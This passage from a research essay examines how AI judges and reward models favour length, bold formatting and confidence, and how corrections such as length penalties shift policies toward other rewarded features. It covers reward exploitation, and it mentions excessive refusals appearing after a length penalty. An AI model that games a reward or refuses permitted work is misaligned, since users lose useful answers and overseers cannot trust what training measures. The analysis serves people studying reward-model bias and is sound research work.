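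On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, all six judges favored bold text more than people did. The weights for this bias ranged from 0.25 to 0.77 per standard deviation, with a mean of 0.59, so averaging the six judges' log-odds would leave most of it in place. All six also gave less credit than people did for creative, engaging responses. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that these shared biases come from similar training data and procedures. But the six judges are not very diverse, since three are GPT models and another is a specialized judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, which is also in the group.

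All six judges gave longer responses less credit than people did, on both data sets, whereas most judges in PRIMEAPE gave them more. Differences in the responses and the human raters could explain the conflict, but so could the method. The model assumes that a judge's score reflects only human preference and the listed features. If the judge also makes random errors, its score is an imperfect measure of human preference, and length can help predict the human vote even when the judge has no bias against long responses, which would make the estimated weight on length too negative. The same problem could also make the weights on creativity too negative, but it is less likely to explain the result for bold text, which the judges preferred more strongly than people did.

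Reducing a judge's bias toward longer responses won't necessarily bring its labels closer to human preferences. If the judge's bias is already weaker than people's, reducing it widens the gap.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested selection rather than labeling by using several reward models together to pick the best of many responses. Lamparth and colleagues report that a separate AI judge rated these responses better than those chosen by a single reward model, but that habits the reward models shared, such as favoring longer summaries, persisted. In PRIMEAPE, ensembles of judges did not beat the best single judge. We would expect both results if the combined models share a substantial part of their error.

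### Correcting the judge

Developers can also try to change the judge's verdicts by changing its instructions. Soumik tested a rubric with five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning), a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a combination of the two that also had the judge compare each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdict reversed.

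Step-by-step reasoning reduced the formatting bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both judges still strongly favored markdown. The combined method did the most for agreement with people, but its effect on length bias was mostly in the wrong direction:

| Judge | Agreement with people, basic prompt | Agreement, combined method | Length bias, basic prompt | Length bias, combined method |
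|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |

The three judges whose agreement improved most all shifted toward preferring longer responses. With 50 pairs per length score, the smaller changes could be chance, but the table does not support the idea that more accurate judges are less biased. Most pairs in an agreement test are not ties, so a judge can improve on them while its verdicts on ties become more one-sided. Claude Sonnet 4 may have shifted partly because it called fewer ties. It called ties on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs with the basic prompt, but on only 4% with step-by-step reasoning. It therefore had to pick a winner in more of the close pairs, and length may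 have decided some of them.

Rubrics may also introduce their own length bias. Many criteria ask whether a response contains something, and a longer response has more chances to contain it. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which such criteria carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and longer responses satisfied more of them. After the policy was trained on that reward, other judges without the rubric rated it higher than the starting model on completeness but lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This was a single training run, but it shows why replacing a judge's general impression with a checklist may not stop drift.

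#### A few human labels

When people have labeled some of the same pairs, developers can use those labels to adjust the judge's scores. Maia Polo and colleagues did this with 20 to 320 human labels and improved the accuracy of the judges' verdicts and the fit of their probabilities. Most of the improvement came from a simple version without features, which rescales the judge's log-odds and resets the thresholds for calling a tie.

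The simple version can't remove a bias toward length, because rescaling shrinks the weights on length and quality equally. It makes the labels less confident and can turn some narrow wins into ties, which may be useful for training. To change the balance between quality and length, the correction has to include length as a feature, and estimating the weight on length takes more human labels.

#### Counterfactual training pairs

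Developers who train a separate reward model can correct it by training it further on new pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response and kept the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs and some from Chatbot Arena.

The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases before this training and 32.5% afterward. Conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had chosen structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones somewhat less often, so training them against both overcorrected. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models,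 barely changed.

The design of the pairs makes overcorrection likely. Suppose the winner is better by d and only the loser has the feature. A reward model that adds b for the feature predicts the winner will be preferred with probability σ(d − b). Lowering b always raises that probability, even when b is already negative, so only the other training data can stop b at zero. Tied pairs with coin-flip labels, like those Moya and colleagues used, would push b toward zero instead.

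The experiment supports one step of the near-tie argument by showing that changing the labels changes what a reward model favors. It is weaker evidence about where the original bias came from. The new pairs were built from pairs with a winner and a loser, usually by making the loser worse, so many of them probably had a clear winner. If pairs with a clear winner can remove a bias, the reward model could also have learned the bias from such pairs.

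Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, but Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) did, using a similar method that targets length. Lamparth and colleagues report that the policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% and its responses became shorter. The gain from changing the training pairs is large, but it comes from one family of small models, and the study did not measure whether the policy had learned other habits.

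### Adjusting for length

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the remedy closest to the near-tie argument. It extends the self-rewarding method by having the model also judge its own judgments. When several responses to a prompt had scores close to the highest, the method used the shortest of them as the chosen response for DPO.

The rule makes sense if the judge is biased toward length. A score of q + b·x includes a bonus for length, so if two responses have the same score, the shorter one must have higher quality. With a bias of 0.2 per standard deviation, a response one standard deviation shorter is better by 0.2 at the same score. If the judge has no such bias, the two responses are equally good and the rule only adds a preference for brevity.

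For the same reason, the rule is a poor test of what made responses longer. It pushes the policy toward shorter responses whether the original growth came from close pairs, clear pairs or the policy leaving the range of the training data. If responses became shorter after training, that would show that close pairs can pass on a length preference, but not that they had passed on the judge's preference before.

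Other methods correct for length in the whole data set or in the reward. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Apparently, most of the model's ability to predict those labels had come from length.

#### Removing length on average but not within a prompt

A correction can also improve the measure it targets and still fail where it matters. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts it from the score. They applied it to five reward models, then used each to choose among 64 responses to every prompt.

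The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. Among responses to the same prompt, where the choice is made, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Four of the five reward models then favored shorter responses on open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, but all five favored longer ones on math problems. The relationship the correction removed came partly from differences between prompts, since some questions call for longer answers than others.

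In length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected choices, the responses chosen after the correction were slightly worse for two reward models, slightly better for two, and not clearly different for one. *One Bias After Another* uses a different correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It improved the choices of four of the five reward models, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%, and made the fifth's worse, at 46.2%. The two papers share several authors, but their results at least show that some corrections work better than others.

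### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

The policies that Lamparth and colleagues trained with a length penalty show how a correction can do harm. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a fixed 8B Skywork reward model. The reward for each response was

reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

With λ at 8, the penalty for an extra 100 tokens was 8 points. Four policies were trained at each of three settings of λ, using different random seeds. Each policy then answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be right.

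| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

At the highest setting, the policy's confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right. There was no clear trend in how often it abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or below the threshold for statistical significance.

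Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias makes training push the model harder toward another feature that the reward favors. They argue that reward models treat confidence as a sign of quality, and that a length penalty discourages the hedging that would otherwise have made answers less confident.

However, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The policy may have had less room to work out its answers, or it may have learned to answer hastily. Accuracy also varied widely between runs at the highest setting, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%.

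Nor does the rise in confidence require a reward model that likes confidence. By the covariance rule, subtracting λ·x from the reward changes the average of any other feature c by about

−λ · Cov(c, x)/β,

where x is length in hundreds of tokens. If hedged responses tend to be longer, confidence and length have a negative covariance, and the penalty raises confidence even under a judge that is indifferent to it. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward for confidence had grown among the trained policy's responses.

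#### The runs without a penalty

In the runs with λ at 0, confidence and accuracy barely moved. This counts against the simple version of the near-tie argument, in which biased judges steadily make policies overconfident. If the reward model favored confidence, the bias was too weak to show up in 600 steps of ordinary training.

The evidence is limited because training was short and updated only a small set of added weights. The policy's ordinary prose could also have become more assertive without changing the probability it stated. Finally, the runs used a reward model rather than an AI judge labeling close pairs, so they test what happens after a reward model exists.

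Length grew by only 12 tokens in these runs, but that figure is less informative because training capped responses at 256 tokens and the starting model already averaged 192, which left little room for growth.

Length penalties have had different side effects in other experiments. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that used the same form of penalty with three 7B and 8B models. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. A policy's behavior under a length penalty may depend on which of its habits are correlated with short responses.

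#### Why a fixed test set can't certify a remedy

Lamparth and colleagues base their proof on that dependence. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of length, a second surface feature, and true quality. A developer removes the length term and checks the result on a fixed set of responses. The scores depend only on the reward model and those responses, whatever test the developer uses.

The effect on a policy depends on something else, namely how the three properties vary together in the policy's own responses. In the proof, all of them follow normal distributions, and removing the length term changes the policy's average by

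- −Cov(length, second feature)/β for the second feature
- −Cov(length, quality)/β for quality.

Four starting policies with different covariances therefore give four different outcomes from the same correction:

| Longer responses from the starting policy | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|
| Are worse | Quality rises |
| Are worse and have more of the second feature | Quality rises, second feature changes |
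| Are slightly better and have more of the second feature | Quality falls slightly, second feature changes |
| Are better | Quality falls |

The test scores are identical in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test response. Testing more features on the same responses doesn't help. It does help to train a policy with and without the correction and compare the two on quality and on every surface feature of interest. The one exception is when the test responses come from the starting policy and the developer knows β. Reweighting those responses can then predict the trained policy's behavior, though not reliably when training favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

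The classification counts any change in another surface feature as "substitution", even a decrease like those in the second and third rows. A correction that reduced two biases at once would therefore not count as a clean success, although a developer might be pleased with it.

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. Another twelve reported better results from a trained policy or from selected responses, but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 provided enough evidence to certify a clean success, and none measured the confidence of the resulting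 policy's responses.
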